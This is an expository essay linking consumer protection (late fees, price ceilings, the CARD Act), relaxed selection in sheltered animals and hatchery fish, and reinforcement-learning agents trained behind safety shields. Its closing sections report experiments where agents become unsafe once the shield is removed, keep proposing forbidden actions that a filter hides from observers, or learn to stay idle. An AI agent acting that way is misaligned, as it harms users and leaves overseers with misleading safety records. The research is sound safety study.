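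Like relaxed selection, cognitive hazard can occur without anyone expecting protection, but it affects how one person learns over a lifetime rather than how a population changes. Klick and Mitchell don't rule out government intervention, but they want regulators to weigh the harm the bias causes, how much accommodating the bias would worsen it, and whether education could reduce it.

The argument has much force only if people notice their errors, remember the lesson and apply it elsewhere. Card fees are easy to notice because they appear on the statement, but the American evidence on the other two conditions is unfavourable. If late fees were limited, people would lose some temporary alertness about late payment, which is a much smaller loss than losing a general ability to make decisions. If the limit later ended, they would be unprepared at first but would start learning again when they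 next paid a full fee.

The British switchers fit the argument better because a single fee could lead them to make a lasting change. If issuers automatically refunded every first late fee, some of these customers might never set up the payment. Others might set it up as soon as they saw the refund notice. None of these studies tested which response is more common.

### Price ceilings and comparison shopping

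Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou (2009), in *Consumer Protection and the Incentive to Become Informed*, raise a similar concern without assuming that consumers are biased. In their model, rational consumers decide whether comparing prices is worth the trouble. A price cap gives them less reason to compare, and the prices they pay may then rise.

*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2014) gives a worked example, restated here in dollars. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply and is worth $100 to every customer. A customer who doesn't compare sees one seller's price at random. Seeing both prices takes effort equivalent to $5.

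The sellers can't settle on a single price. If both charged $60, either could charge $59 and win every customer who compares. If both charged almost nothing, either could do better by raising its price and selling only to customers who see no other. So each seller picks its price at random from a range. Let σ be the share of customers who compare and F(p) the probability that a seller charges p or less. Every price p in the range must earn the same as charging $100 to the seller's half of the customers who don't compare:

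[σ(1 − F(p)) + ½(1 − σ)] × p = ½(1 − σ) × 100.

Solving this gives the average price without comparing:

100 × (1 − σ)/(2σ) × ln[(1 + σ)/(1 − σ)].

When more customers compare prices, both sellers charge less, which also benefits customers who see only one price. Customers keep switching to comparison until it saves them only $5. In the stable outcome, about 95% compare. Now suppose a regulator caps the price at $50, so that 50 replaces the 100 in both formulas.

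| | No ceiling | $50 ceiling, before customers adjust | $50 ceiling, after customers adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who compare | 95% | 95% | 74% |
| Average price without comparing | $9.90 | $5.00 | $16.70 |
| Average price after comparing | $4.90 | $2.50 | $11.70 |
| Saving from comparing | $5.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Sellers' revenue per customer | $5.20 | $2.60 | $13.00 |

At first the ceiling halves every price. But comparing prices now saves only $2.50 and still takes $5 worth of effort, so some people stop. More customers then see only one seller's price, so sellers charge more. Including the effort of comparing, everyone's total expense ends up about 70% higher than before, and the sellers' revenue more than doubles. Each person who stops comparing makes a sensible decision but raises prices for everyone else.

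By the same formulas, if the ceiling were below about $48, comparing could never save $5, so nobody would do it and both sellers would charge the ceiling. In this example, partial protection does the most harm, and customers would be better off than with no ceiling only if the regulator set it below about $10.

These results depend on everyone finding comparison equally troublesome. If some people always compare and the rest never do, a ceiling changes nobody's behaviour and lowers prices for both groups. A ceiling would also help if the market were already stuck with nobody comparing, by cutting everyone's price from $100 to $50.

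Evidence from actual price ceilings is ambiguous. Many US states limited credit-card interest rates in the 1980s, often to 18%, and for much of the decade average rates were higher in states with a ceiling than in states without one. Victor Stango and Christopher Knittel documented this pattern and thought the ceiling gave banks an obvious rate to coordinate on. Armstrong points out that less comparison shopping could also produce it. The state averages alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

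In a volume published by the Swedish Competition Authority (Konkurrensverket, 2012), Armstrong adds an informal claim closer to Klick and Mitchell's. He suggests that people who pay an unexpectedly high card penalty will usually be more vigilant in future, and that such market skills often carry over to other markets. The American card data support the claim about vigilance, at least for a few months, but count against the carry-over to other markets. If paying a late fee barely helps people avoid a cash-advance fee on the same card, it probably doesn't help them much when they choose an energy supplier.

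### The CARD Act

In 2009 the US Congress passed the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act, or CARD Act, which restricted late fees and stopped issuers from charging over-limit fees unless the customer opted in. Critics expected issuers to recover the money through other charges.

*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2014) tested this with data on more than 150 million accounts, comparing changes in costs on consumer cards, which the Act covered, and small-business cards, which it didn't. The fee limits cut annual borrowing costs by 1.7% of the average balance, and by more than 5.5% for customers with the lowest credit scores. The study found no evidence of an offsetting rise in interest charges. Gathergood and colleagues cite a total saving of $11.9 billion a year from the version published in 2015.

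*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* attributes this to customers' inattention to these fees and to limited competition among issuers. In a highly competitive market, issuers would use their fee income to attract customers with low interest rates, so losing that income would force rates up. Where competition is weak, issuers keep the income as profit. They have presumably already set interest rates at the most profitable level, so a limit on fees gives them no new reason to raise rates.

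The result counts against the prediction that protection must cost consumers more in the end. It is a weaker test of Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou's model, which concerns the advertised price, because late fees are in the small print. Armstrong says the model still needs to be extended to such charges.

Klick and Mitchell's argument remains almost untested, because the main estimates measure costs, not later mistakes, and costs can fall even if mistakes increase. If a limit cut a late fee from $35 to $25 and customers became more careless, paying late 20% more often, they would still pay about 14% less in late fees overall, consistent with the savings in the study.

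Fee income gives a rough idea of how much feedback survived the Act. According to Gathergood and colleagues, US issuers collected about $900 million a month in late fees and $300 million in over-limit fees before the Act. Afterwards, late fees still brought in about $600 million a month, but over-limit fees almost disappeared. Americans were therefore still charged for paying late, though less than before. Feedback on over-limit spending changed more completely, because unless the customer has opted in, a purchase above the limit is either declined, which is hard to miss, or goes through without a fee, in which case the customer learns nothing from it.

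Overdraft fees suggest that many people don't learn even without such limits. Americans paid $38.5 billion in overdraft fees in 2009, nearly double the amount in 2000, and about 14% of accounts produced 93% of the revenue, according to the Konkurrensverket volume. Some of these customers were probably short of money rather than inattentive, and the figures don't show whether the same people paid year after year. But it would be surprising for so few accounts to produce so much of the revenue if fees mainly worked as lessons.

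### Mortgages and other rare decisions

All this evidence comes from mistakes that people can repeat every month. Supporters of consumer protection can reply that the most expensive financial decisions are made rarely, so protection there removes little useful feedback. Gathergood and colleagues also contrast cards, which give quick and visible feedback, with mortgage refinancing and pension choices. Someone who misses a chance to refinance at a lower rate never receives a bill for the mistake. If the lesson of a bad mortgage faded by 10% a month, almost none of it would remain when the borrower took out another seven years later.

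Lessons from large losses may last longer than lessons from card fees. Agarwal and colleagues cite Justin Gallagher's finding that the share of people with flood insurance rises by 9 percentage points in the year a flood hits their community and takes eight years to return to its earlier level. But everyone in a flooded town sees the damage and can talk about it, while a borrower may never find out that their mortgage was overpriced.

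The reply is therefore a good answer to Klick and Mitchell, whose argument depends on learning from errors, but it doesn't answer Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou, because comparing prices can save consumers money the first time they do it. A first-time borrower who believes that regulators have removed every bad mortgage may not bother to get a second quote. How much that matters depends on how many borrowers would have compared lenders without the protection.

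## Animals sheltered from predators, in the wild and in captivity

A cardholder who has grown careless can learn again from the next late fee, but a prey animal may not survive its first mistake, so it depends partly on inherited caution. When predators disappear, a population can lose that caution over generations without any animal learning or deciding anything. Biologists have followed populations on islands, in caves, in lakes and in breeding centres to see how often this happens and how fast. Wild animals bear the whole loss from their mistakes, while keepers of captive animals prevent most losses and also influence which animals breed.

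### How fast unused traits disappear

An unused trait erodes slowly if it is harmless and disappears faster if it reduces survival or reproduction. The slow erosion involves mutation and genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is, which is strongest in small populations. An unused trait can also persist because its genes support something else the animal needs. Lahti and colleagues call this "buttressing pleiotropy"; pleiotropy is the influence of one gene on several traits.

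Some arithmetic shows how far apart these speeds are. Suppose that in each generation mutation disables a given copy of a gene with probability u = 0.00001. If nothing else acts on the gene, the share of copies that still work after t generations is (1 − u)^t, which falls to half after

t = ln 2 / u ≈ 69,000 generations.

Now suppose that keeping the trait costs 1% of fitness, so that animals with it leave 99 offspring for every 100 that animals without it leave. The ratio of disabled to working copies then grows by a factor of 1/0.99 per generation. For disabled copies to go from 1% to 50% of the total, that ratio must rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes

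t = ln 99 / ln(1/0.99) ≈ 460 generations.

If the working gene reduced fitness by 10%, this would take only about 44 generations. Mutation must first produce disabled copies, which adds roughly 240 generations in a large population when the reduction is 1%. Over the same 700 generations, mutation alone would disable only 0.7% of copies. These calculations leave out chance and assume that each copy of the gene has a separate effect.

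Some traits have harmful side effects from the start. Many *Culex* mosquitoes resist insecticide because of a changed nerve enzyme, which works less well than the normal one. Resistant mosquitoes are smaller, survive the winter less often and fall prey to other animals more often. They still do better than other mosquitoes while people spray, but once the spraying stops they have only the disadvantages. These disadvantages can shrink, because later mutations may repair the side effects. In a New England population of potato beetles, one of the disadvantages of resistance shrank between 1999 and 2005.

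According to Lahti and colleagues, most studies that specifically looked for selection against an unused trait found it. Biologists had long assumed that such traits decay gradually through mutation.

### Armour, eyes and old habits

The threespine stickleback, a small fish, has bony plates along its sides that protect it from larger fish. Populations that moved from the sea into lakes, where such predators are scarcer, have repeatedly lost much of this armour. The plates are less needed there, and producing them also slows a young fish's growth in fresh water but not in salt water, possibly because fresh water has fewer of the dissolved minerals that go into them.

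The same lake fish kept most of their defensive behaviour. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* reviews a comparison of ocean sticklebacks with two lake populations, one without predators and one recently exposed to introduced trout. The lake fish showed little general reduction in their responses to predators, and the population with trout had, if anything, become more responsive. In another lake, people introduced pike where the sticklebacks had reduced armour, and the reduced armour contributed to that population's extinction. The outcome when predators arrived depended on which defences the fish had kept and which predator they faced.

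Eye loss in cavefish involves both slow decay and active selection. The Mexican tetra lives in surface rivers and in dark caves, where several populations have lost their eyes. When one of the molecular signals that shape its head is strong, the developing lens dies, but more taste buds form. Selection for finding food by taste might therefore cause blindness as a side effect.

Emma Roback, Suzanne McGaugh and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 138 tetras from 12 populations and looked for mutations that cut a protein short. In some cave populations, up to 30% of these mutations had become common, compared with less than 2% in any surface population. The results, which the Society for Molecular Biology and Evolution summarises, mostly fit relaxed selection, but there are signs that losing a few of the genes was an advantage. When the researchers disabled one of these, *pde6c*, in surface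 fish, the fish had smaller eyes and reacted less to moving patterns, though this doesn't prove that cave fish benefited from the change.

In Africa, cuckoos lay eggs in the nests of village weavers. Settlers took the weavers to Hispaniola and Mauritius, where cuckoos don't do this. At least 100 to 200 years later, the island weavers still throw out foreign eggs, but they are worse at spotting them because their own eggs have become less distinctive and less uniform. A test that measures only whether a sheltered agent still checks for errors could miss that it has lost some of the information it needs to detect them.

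California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom, but they still recognise rattlesnakes and throw sand at them. Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for an estimated three million years, are not resistant to the venom and do not recognise rattlesnakes.

Behaviour may last longer than bodily defences because it takes time and energy only when something triggers it. A squirrel that never meets a snake uses no energy throwing sand at one. Defensive behaviour may also last because it shares nerves and hormones with feeding and mating. Some male crickets in Hawaii have lost the wing structures that make their song, because the song attracts a parasitic fly, but they have kept moving their wings as if singing for at least 50 generations. The movement takes a lot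 of energy, but a mutation that stopped it would probably disrupt other movements too. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* notes that nobody has yet tested statistically whether behaviour generally outlasts other traits.

Partial shelter can have much less effect than complete shelter. In tammar wallabies, small relatives of the kangaroo, even one remaining predator species can be enough to maintain defensive behaviour. If the same watchfulness protects an animal from both eagles and foxes, it stays useful after the foxes are removed.

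Guppies in Trinidad became more resistant to a parasite after being protected from it, though biologists had expected the opposite. Dargent, Scott and colleagues (2013), in *Repeated rapid evolution of increased resistance to parasites after experimental elimination*, moved fish from one stream into four guppy-free streams and kept them free of a common parasite. After one and two years, they caught fish from the old and new sites and bred them in the laboratory for two generations, so that differences in upbringing couldn't explain the results. They then infected the fish one by one. Resistance had risen in three of the four streams and hadn't changed significantly in the fourth. The fish they tested were the fourth- and eighth-generation descendants of the transplanted guppies, according to *Experimental elimination of parasites in nature* (2013).

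Dargent told Gizmodo that the team suspected a change in predators. The new streams had fewer predators, so the move had removed two dangers at once. A fish that is likely to live longer gains more from fighting off an infection. *Pace of life predicts parasite resistance and fecundity tolerance* supports this idea, because guppies from upper river courses, which live and breed more slowly, also invested more in resistance than guppies from lower courses. The study compared existing populations, so an experiment that removed only the predators would be a better test.

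### Selection inside a hatchery

A fish hatchery is a safety net that protects young fish from predators and hunger, so it relaxes selection on traits that help them survive those threats. It also creates new selection pressures, because some fish cope better than others with crowded tanks, artificial food and unfamiliar diseases. *Loss of plasticity in maturation timing after ten years of captive spawning* calls this domestication selection and notes that it can operate alongside relaxed selection.

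Most of the evidence comes from salmon and steelhead, which are rainbow trout that migrate to the sea and return to a river to breed. To support a declining population, a hatchery catches adults, breeds them, raises their young for up to a year and releases them. The fish then spend the rest of their lives in the wild. When they return to spawn, researchers take genetic samples from the adults and later from their offspring, match the two, and calculate relative reproductive success:

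average offspring per hatchery-reared fish / average offspring per wild-born fish.

A value of 1 means that both groups did equally well in the river. Christie, Ford and Blouin (2014), in *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild*, combined 51 estimates from six studies of four species. All the hatcheries used local fish as parents, which should have kept any damage small. On average, the hatchery-reared fish had only half the success of wild-born ones, and males did worse than females. Four of the studies had these results:

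| River and species | Wild fish among the hatchery parents | Success relative to wild-born fish |
|---|---|---|
| Wenatchee, Chinook salmon | 30% | 0.45 |
| Umpqua, coho salmon | 50% | 0.64 |
| Hood, steelhead | All | 0.74 |
| Malbaie, Atlantic salmon | Nearly all | 0.49 |

The Hood River figure rises to 0.85 with a generous correction for the hatchery fish that anglers caught in the early years. Using wild parents didn't guarantee a good result, as the Malbaie figure shows.

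These numbers show how badly hatchery fish do outside, which relaxed selection alone could explain, but relaxed selection would not make the fish do better inside the hatchery. *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding* (Christie, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier work on the Hood River steelhead, including a 2012 study by Christie and others. First-generation hatchery fish had 15% lower lifetime reproductive success than wild-born fish when they bred in the river, but nearly twice as much when they bred in the hatchery. *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster* therefore attributes the difference to rapid adaptation to captivity, and reports that the offspring of hatchery fish grow faster in a hatchery but survive worse in the wild.

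Such a large advantage can change a population quickly. If a single gene variant doubled reproductive success in captivity, it would go from 1% to 50% of the population in about seven generations, compared with 460 for the variant that saves 1%. Real adaptation surely involves many genes with smaller effects. But if steelhead are typical, protection harms populations mainly by favouring new traits, and less through the slow decay of unused defences.

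Experiments on fruit flies support this. In *Dynamics of genetic adaptation to captivity*, the reproductive fitness of large captive populations, measured in captivity, rose to 3.33 times its starting value over 87 generations, and about half of the gain came in the first 15. In *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations*, 23 populations that had spent 50 generations in captivity were 64% to 86% less fit than control flies when moved to harsher "wild" conditions. The smallest and largest populations did worst. Inbreeding harmed the small ones, while large populations have more genetic variation and can adapt more closely to captivity, so making a captive population larger does not prevent this kind of change.

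A hatchery fish may breed with wild fish, so it doesn't bear all of the resulting loss itself. Araki, Cooper and Blouin (2009), in *Carry-over effect of captive breeding reduces reproductive fitness of wild-born descendants*, studied fish born in the Hood River to hatchery parents. According to a project report on CBFish, a website about fish projects in the Columbia River basin, wild-born fish with one hatchery parent averaged 87% of the reproductive fitness of fish with two wild parents. Those with two hatchery parents averaged 37%, far below the roughly 76% expected if each hatchery parent had separately reduced fitness to 87%. Some of the damage therefore remained after a full generation of natural selection in the river.

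Recovery could take far longer. If an inherited variant cut success in the river by 15% and half the population carried it, natural selection would need about 28 generations to bring that share down to 1%, even if the hatchery released no more fish. Managers can reduce the damage by sheltering fish for less time. In the Umpqua and Malbaie studies, fish released as very young fry later did better than those kept in the hatchery until they were ready to migrate, though both groups did worse than wild-born fish.

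Not every hatchery has had these problems. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness* used 13 years of data and 7,481 genotyped Chinook salmon, and found almost no significant difference in reproductive success between hatchery and wild fish. In some single years, a difference would have been statistically detectable only if hatchery fish did at least 50% worse. Combining the years should have made a moderate loss easier to detect, so any loss in this population was probably small.

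The claim that one generation is enough also has weaknesses. In the Wenatchee River, steelhead with even one hatchery parent did worse than wild fish. But the hatchery line might have included fish from an older captive stock, in which case the difference could have built up over many generations (*Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead (Oncorhynchus mykiss)*).

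### Inherited change or missing experience

A captive-born animal may fail in the wild because it inherited weaker defences or because it has never met a predator. Training before release can supply the missing experience, but it can't replace lost genes.

Moose can learn caution within a lifetime. Where people have exterminated wolves, moose are less watchful, and they don't become watchful just by growing up. But when wolves return, mothers that lose a calf quickly become more alert, much as the cardholders became more careful after paying a fee.

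Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, lost a wariness of predators that they could not easily relearn. In 2003, conservationists moved some of them to a predator-free island to protect them from poisonous cane toads. After only 13 generations there, Chris Jolly and colleagues presented island and mainland quolls with the smell of dingoes and cats. Mainland quolls avoided the smell, as did their captive-born young, which had never met either predator, but island quolls did not. Lack of experience probably does not explain the difference, since the mainland young had none either. Thirteen generations is also far too short a time for mutation alone to remove the response, so either caution was a disadvantage on the island or the few founders happened to lack it.

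In 2007, Araki, Cooper and Blouin compared two groups of Hood River steelhead raised in the same hatchery, one with two wild parents and the other with a hatchery parent. Both groups had missed the same experience of the river, but the fish with a hatchery parent had significantly lower success there. The 2014 review by Christie and colleagues reports no such difference in the Wenatchee Chinook or the Umpqua coho, where the effects of rearing may be more important. Yet a lack of river experience can hardly explain the whole deficit in Umpqua males, which had only 62% of the success of wild males even when the hatchery released them before their first meal.

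In a 2026 study, Christie and colleagues looked for inherited changes in gene activity. They caught returning steelhead from the Siletz River in Oregon, some wild-born and some that had spent their first year in a hatchery. In each of 15 sets, they crossed a hatchery female and a wild female with a hatchery male and a wild male, and raised all the young under identical conditions. The activity of 385 genes differed between young with two hatchery parents and young with two wild parents.

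The mixed families were used to check whether mothers passed on an effect of their own upbringing, for instance through the quality of their eggs. If they did, young with a hatchery mother and a wild father should have differed from young with a wild mother and a hatchery father about as much as the unmixed families differed from each other. Only five genes differed in activity between the two mixed groups. The remaining explanations are selection in the hatchery and epigenetic change, meaning inherited chemical marks that alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. These marks might fade after a few generations in the wild, while a change in gene frequencies would have to reverse through selection. The study measured gene activity in very young fish, so it can't show which of the 385 differences affect survival.

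M. Elsbeth McPhee's 2004 work on oldfield mice fits relaxed selection better than the steelhead data do. She compared lines of mice that had spent different numbers of generations in captivity, up to 35. The longer a line had been captive, the less likely its mice were to take cover after seeing a simulated predator, and the more the mice differed from one another. One would expect this greater variety when predators no longer kill the animals that react oddly, whereas adaptation to captivity would more naturally push all the mice toward the same new behaviour.

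Results from actual releases usually mix the effects of inheritance and experience, because captive animals are compared with wild-caught ones, which have both wild parents and wild experience. Griffith and colleagues reported in 1989 that 75% of releases of wild-caught animals succeeded, compared with 38% for captive animals. In 1996, Wolf and colleagues found a smaller gap, 71% against 50%. Jule, Leaver and Lea reviewed carnivore releases in 2008 and found that captive-born animals were less likely to survive than wild-caught ones, and especially prone to starvation, disease and failure to avoid predators or rivals.

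Training trials come closer, because they change only the animals' experience. Yolanda van Heezik and colleagues trained captive-bred houbara bustards, large ground-living birds, before releasing them in Saudi Arabia. Birds trained with a live fox survived better than untrained birds, but training with a model fox didn't improve survival. Debra Shier and Donald Owings exposed young prairie dogs to predators, including a live ferret and a rattlesnake. Those trained alongside an experienced adult were more likely to be alive a year after release than those trained without one.

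Gradual release gives animals time to learn while some protection remains, for example in a pen at the release site with extra food. In 2019, Tetzlaff, Sperry and DeGregorio pooled trials of predator training, more natural enclosures and gradual release, and found that prepared animals survived more often overall. Much of the disadvantage of captive animals must therefore come from missing experience. But training builds on responses an animal already has, so it may help less in a population that has stopped reacting to predators, like the island quolls.

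### From fish to firms

For relaxed selection to weaken caution in a protected market, agents must pass their habits to the next generation. Firms do this when new employees copy old routines, and developers do it when they build the next version of an AI agent from the last. The agents must also differ in how careful they are. Père David's deer have lived in captivity for about 800 years with few or no ticks, yet they still groom as if they had them. All living members of the species descend from 18 captive animals, which may have left too little genetic variation for the habit to disappear. A fleet of identical AI agents would also lack variation.

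Caution must also have a drawback, or it will decay only as slowly as a harmless gene. Checking before retrying a payment slows an AI agent down, but the habit may survive if it also prevents mistakes that nobody refunds, just as the wallabies stay watchful when one predator remains.

The rates at which animals lose their defenses don't apply to software agents. A developer who updated an agent every month would take 38 years to reach 460 generations, but a developer doesn't have to wait for a variant to spread. One who tests ten versions and keeps the fastest can remove a time-consuming habit from the whole fleet in a single update. The developer can restore it just as quickly by going back to an earlier version, whereas a fish population can regain a lost variant only through a new mutation or through fish from elsewhere. Removing protection from trained software does bring its own difficulties,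 however.

People can also prepare before protection ends. A shop that hears in May that a guarantee will expire in July can start checking its orders in June, whereas hatchery fish do not prepare for release into the river. But foresight also helps people abuse protection. Steelhead succeed in a hatchery by growing and breeding there, while a firm can study the terms of its protection and claim for invented losses. Exploitation can therefore go further in a market than it has among hatchery fish.

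The largest difference between sheltered animals and AI agents is who bears the loss once the protection ends. A released fish that ignores predators dies and leaves no offspring, so selection for caution resumes immediately. If refunds end and an AI agent still pays twice, the user loses the money, and the agent keeps running until the user stops using it or the provider changes it.

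## Software agents trained behind a safety shield

A developer can restore a careful habit by going back to an earlier version of an AI agent, but only if that version had the habit. An agent trained only under protection may never have acquired it. Researchers who train software by trial and error have tested this by switching off the protection and counting accidents.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called a reward, which is positive for progress and negative for harm. Over many attempts it builds a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Many versions of the method keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and correct it after every step:

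Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent at first acts almost at random, so it learns which actions lead to crashes by trying them.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to prevent crashes by adding a shield, a component that stops unsafe actions before they take effect. One kind of shield removes unsafe actions from the list the agent chooses from. Another lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Both kinds need a rough model of the environment to look ahead. In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank, and the valve must stay open for at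 least three seconds once opened. Up to two litres flow in each second, so the shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

### What the learner no longer experiences

Suppose a robot comes to a crossing where going straight leads into a pit and loses 100 points, while turning earns 10. At most other crossings, going straight earns 12. These invented numbers illustrate what the robot would record about going straight at the dangerous crossing.

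| Training | What happens when the robot would go straight | Its estimate for going straight | Its choice without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | It falls and loses 100 | −100 | Turns |
| Shield removes the option | It never tries | About 12, by analogy with other crossings | Goes straight |
| Shield turns the robot and credits the reward to its original choice | It earns 10 | 10 | Either |
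| Shield turns the robot and penalises its original choice | It records a loss of 100 | −100 | Turns |

In the second and third rows, the robot has learned correctly about the world it trained in, where going straight at that crossing did no harm. Alshiekh and colleagues show that standard learning methods still work behind a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another environment. The robot doesn't need to know that the shield exists, so this resembles relaxed selection more than moral hazard.

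Alshiekh and colleagues warned that even a penalised agent might end up with unsafe actions in its final policy, although the last row suggests that a penalty solves the problem. They recommended leaving the shield on after training in every case.

### A game of Snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested penalties for blocked actions in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield calculated the chance of a collision over the next 15 steps and blocked corridors that were too risky. Some training runs had no penalty, while in others the agent received a reward of −100 for every blocked action, whether or not it would have chosen that action.

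The researchers trained a conservative agent, rewarded mostly for eating apples, and a reckless one, rewarded little for apples and much for winning by any means. Training lasted 270,000 steps. All the shielded agents collected more reward during training than the unshielded ones. The shielded reckless agents settled on a risky style of play, winning mainly by cutting off the opponent rather than eating apples at a safe distance.

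After training, each version of the reckless agent played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one.

| Training | Wins with the shield on | Wins with the shield off | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 | 43 |
| Silent shield, blocking risks above 1% | 906 | 698 | 208 |
| Shield with penalty, blocking risks above 1% | 919 | 776 | 143 |
| Shield with penalty, blocking risks above 50% | 925 | 741 | 184 |

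Könighofer and colleagues published the collision counts only as graphs, which show that the reckless agent avoided collisions best when it had trained without a shield. The wins give a rough idea of how many collisions there were. No agent lost through a collision with the shield on, so the drop in the last column comes mostly from collisions that the shield would have prevented. The penalty removed about 40% of the extra drop caused by silent shielding. The penalty also helped the conservative agent, but only when the shield was strict.

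Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too long before the harm. A snake that enters the wrong corridor may crash many steps later, and the unshielded agent learns first that its final move was bad and then, working backwards, that entering the corridor was. The penalised agent loses 100 at the crossing, before anything has gone wrong, and must work out which positions of the two long snakes make a corridor dangerous without ever seeing one lead to a crash. It also gets no practice at escaping from a dangerous corridor, which it needs once the shield is removed.

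### Mazes with the shield withdrawn

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reported a more encouraging result from six small grid worlds. The agents could see only part of their surroundings, and their tasks included crossing a maze of hidden traps, evading a faster robot and driving a rover without running out of fuel. Some agents trained behind a shield for 1,000 episodes, or attempts at the task, and then continued without it. For others, the researchers gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0.

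The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one per episode. Training lasted 5,000 episodes.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The agents that suddenly lost the shield had no violations in the first 1,000 episodes but failed in nearly half of the remaining 4,000. They still had about half as many violations overall as agents that never had a shield. Agents whose shield faded out earned almost as much reward as those that kept it.

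The agents crashed less during the fade partly because the shield was still catching some mistakes. But if the agents had needed a certain number of crashes to learn caution, fading would have spread those crashes out without reducing the total so much. A likely reason is that the learning method, REINFORCE, evaluates each episode as a whole. After a sudden switch-off, many episodes fail, and the method can discard good moves along with bad ones. During a fade, most episodes still succeed, so the method can more easily link the rare failures to the moves that caused them. Gradual release may help captive animals for a similar reason.

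### Why the results differ

The shield helped the maze agents find the reward, which the snakes could do without it. Apples are common in Snake, so an unshielded agent soon learns what earns reward. With the shield on, all four reckless agents played about equally well. In the mazes, reward comes mainly at the goal. An agent moving at random through the maze of traps crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the goal after about 47. The shielded agent therefore learned how to reach the goal, and it kept that knowledge after the shield was removed.

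Without such knowledge, an agent can respond to its losses by learning to do nothing, which is useless for the task. In a task with patrolling robots, Carr and colleagues' unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner, where it was safe but never reached the goal. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, found the same problem in a grid where stepping on lava carried a penalty of 1,000 and reaching the goal earned a reward of 10. Agents trained with several standard methods, including some designed for safety, learned to hardly move.

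The type of danger also varied. If a trap is fixed, an agent that repeats a safe route stays safe after the shield is removed. In Snake, new dangers keep arising because the opponent moves and the reckless agent has to approach it to win. The shield made little difference in Carr and colleagues' evasion task because it seldom blocked anything, and the actions it did block rarely led to a collision.

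The biggest difference may be whether the agents could keep learning once the shield was gone. The Snake agents played their test games with fixed policies, so they could not learn from a crash, while the maze agents had thousands more episodes to adjust, even after a sudden switch-off. Könighofer and colleagues therefore measured what an agent knows when the shield is removed, while Carr and colleagues measured how well it recovers afterward. Fading out the shield in Snake would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference, but neither group ran that test.

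Both experiments used small worlds that a shield could analyse in full or several steps ahead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tool that still works only when a computer can list every possible state. They compared training with and without a shield but didn't test what happens when the shield is removed. In one of their tasks, an unshielded agent learned to reach its goal reasonably often but kept slipping into lava throughout training, so losses alone don't guarantee that an agent learns caution either.

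### Penalties and silent correction

Much recent work on robots avoids the problem by never removing the shield, which engineers often call a safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not reduce the performance an agent can eventually reach, provided the same filter stays on during deployment. The proof does not cover the agent without the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the robot learns to choose strategies that the filter rarely has to override.

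Designers who want the agent itself to propose safer actions must decide what to record when the filter steps in. A 2026 overview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommends learning from the action the filter carried out, since otherwise the agent credits results to an action it never took. This keeps the estimates accurate but teaches the agent nothing about the blocked action. *BALLAST* (2026), a system that protects industrial control networks, instead stores the blocked action with a penalty. The paper warns that storing the safe replacement with the penalty would teach the agent that the replacement is bad.

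*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses the executed action to learn how the world works, and the proposed action, with a penalty, to train the policy. The penalty is the distance between the two:

penalised reward = reward − ‖proposed action − filtered action‖.

If the filter allows a speed of 4, a robot that requests 5 receives a penalty of 1, and one that requests 9 receives a penalty of 5. The agent therefore learns which direction is safer, whereas with a flat penalty of 100 it learns only that it exceeded the limit. The graded penalty might reduce the difficulty that Könighofer and colleagues identified, but the agent is still penalized before any harm occurs.

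Penalties have their own drawbacks. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the penalised agents settled for worse routes, and the only agent to find the best route was a shielded one that received no penalty. Penalties also do not always stop an agent from proposing forbidden actions. In *BALLAST*, the shield was still blocking about 10% of actions after the policy had settled. Not all of those actions would have caused damage, because the shield includes a safety margin, but an observer who counted only violations would have seen none.

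Agents trained behind a safety filter can learn some caution while still experiencing some failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* reports a 2025 experiment with a drifting car in which the filter made heavy corrections early in training and few by the end. The car could still stray far enough from its path to end the episode early, so the filter left the agent exposed to part of the loss, much as an insurance deductible does.

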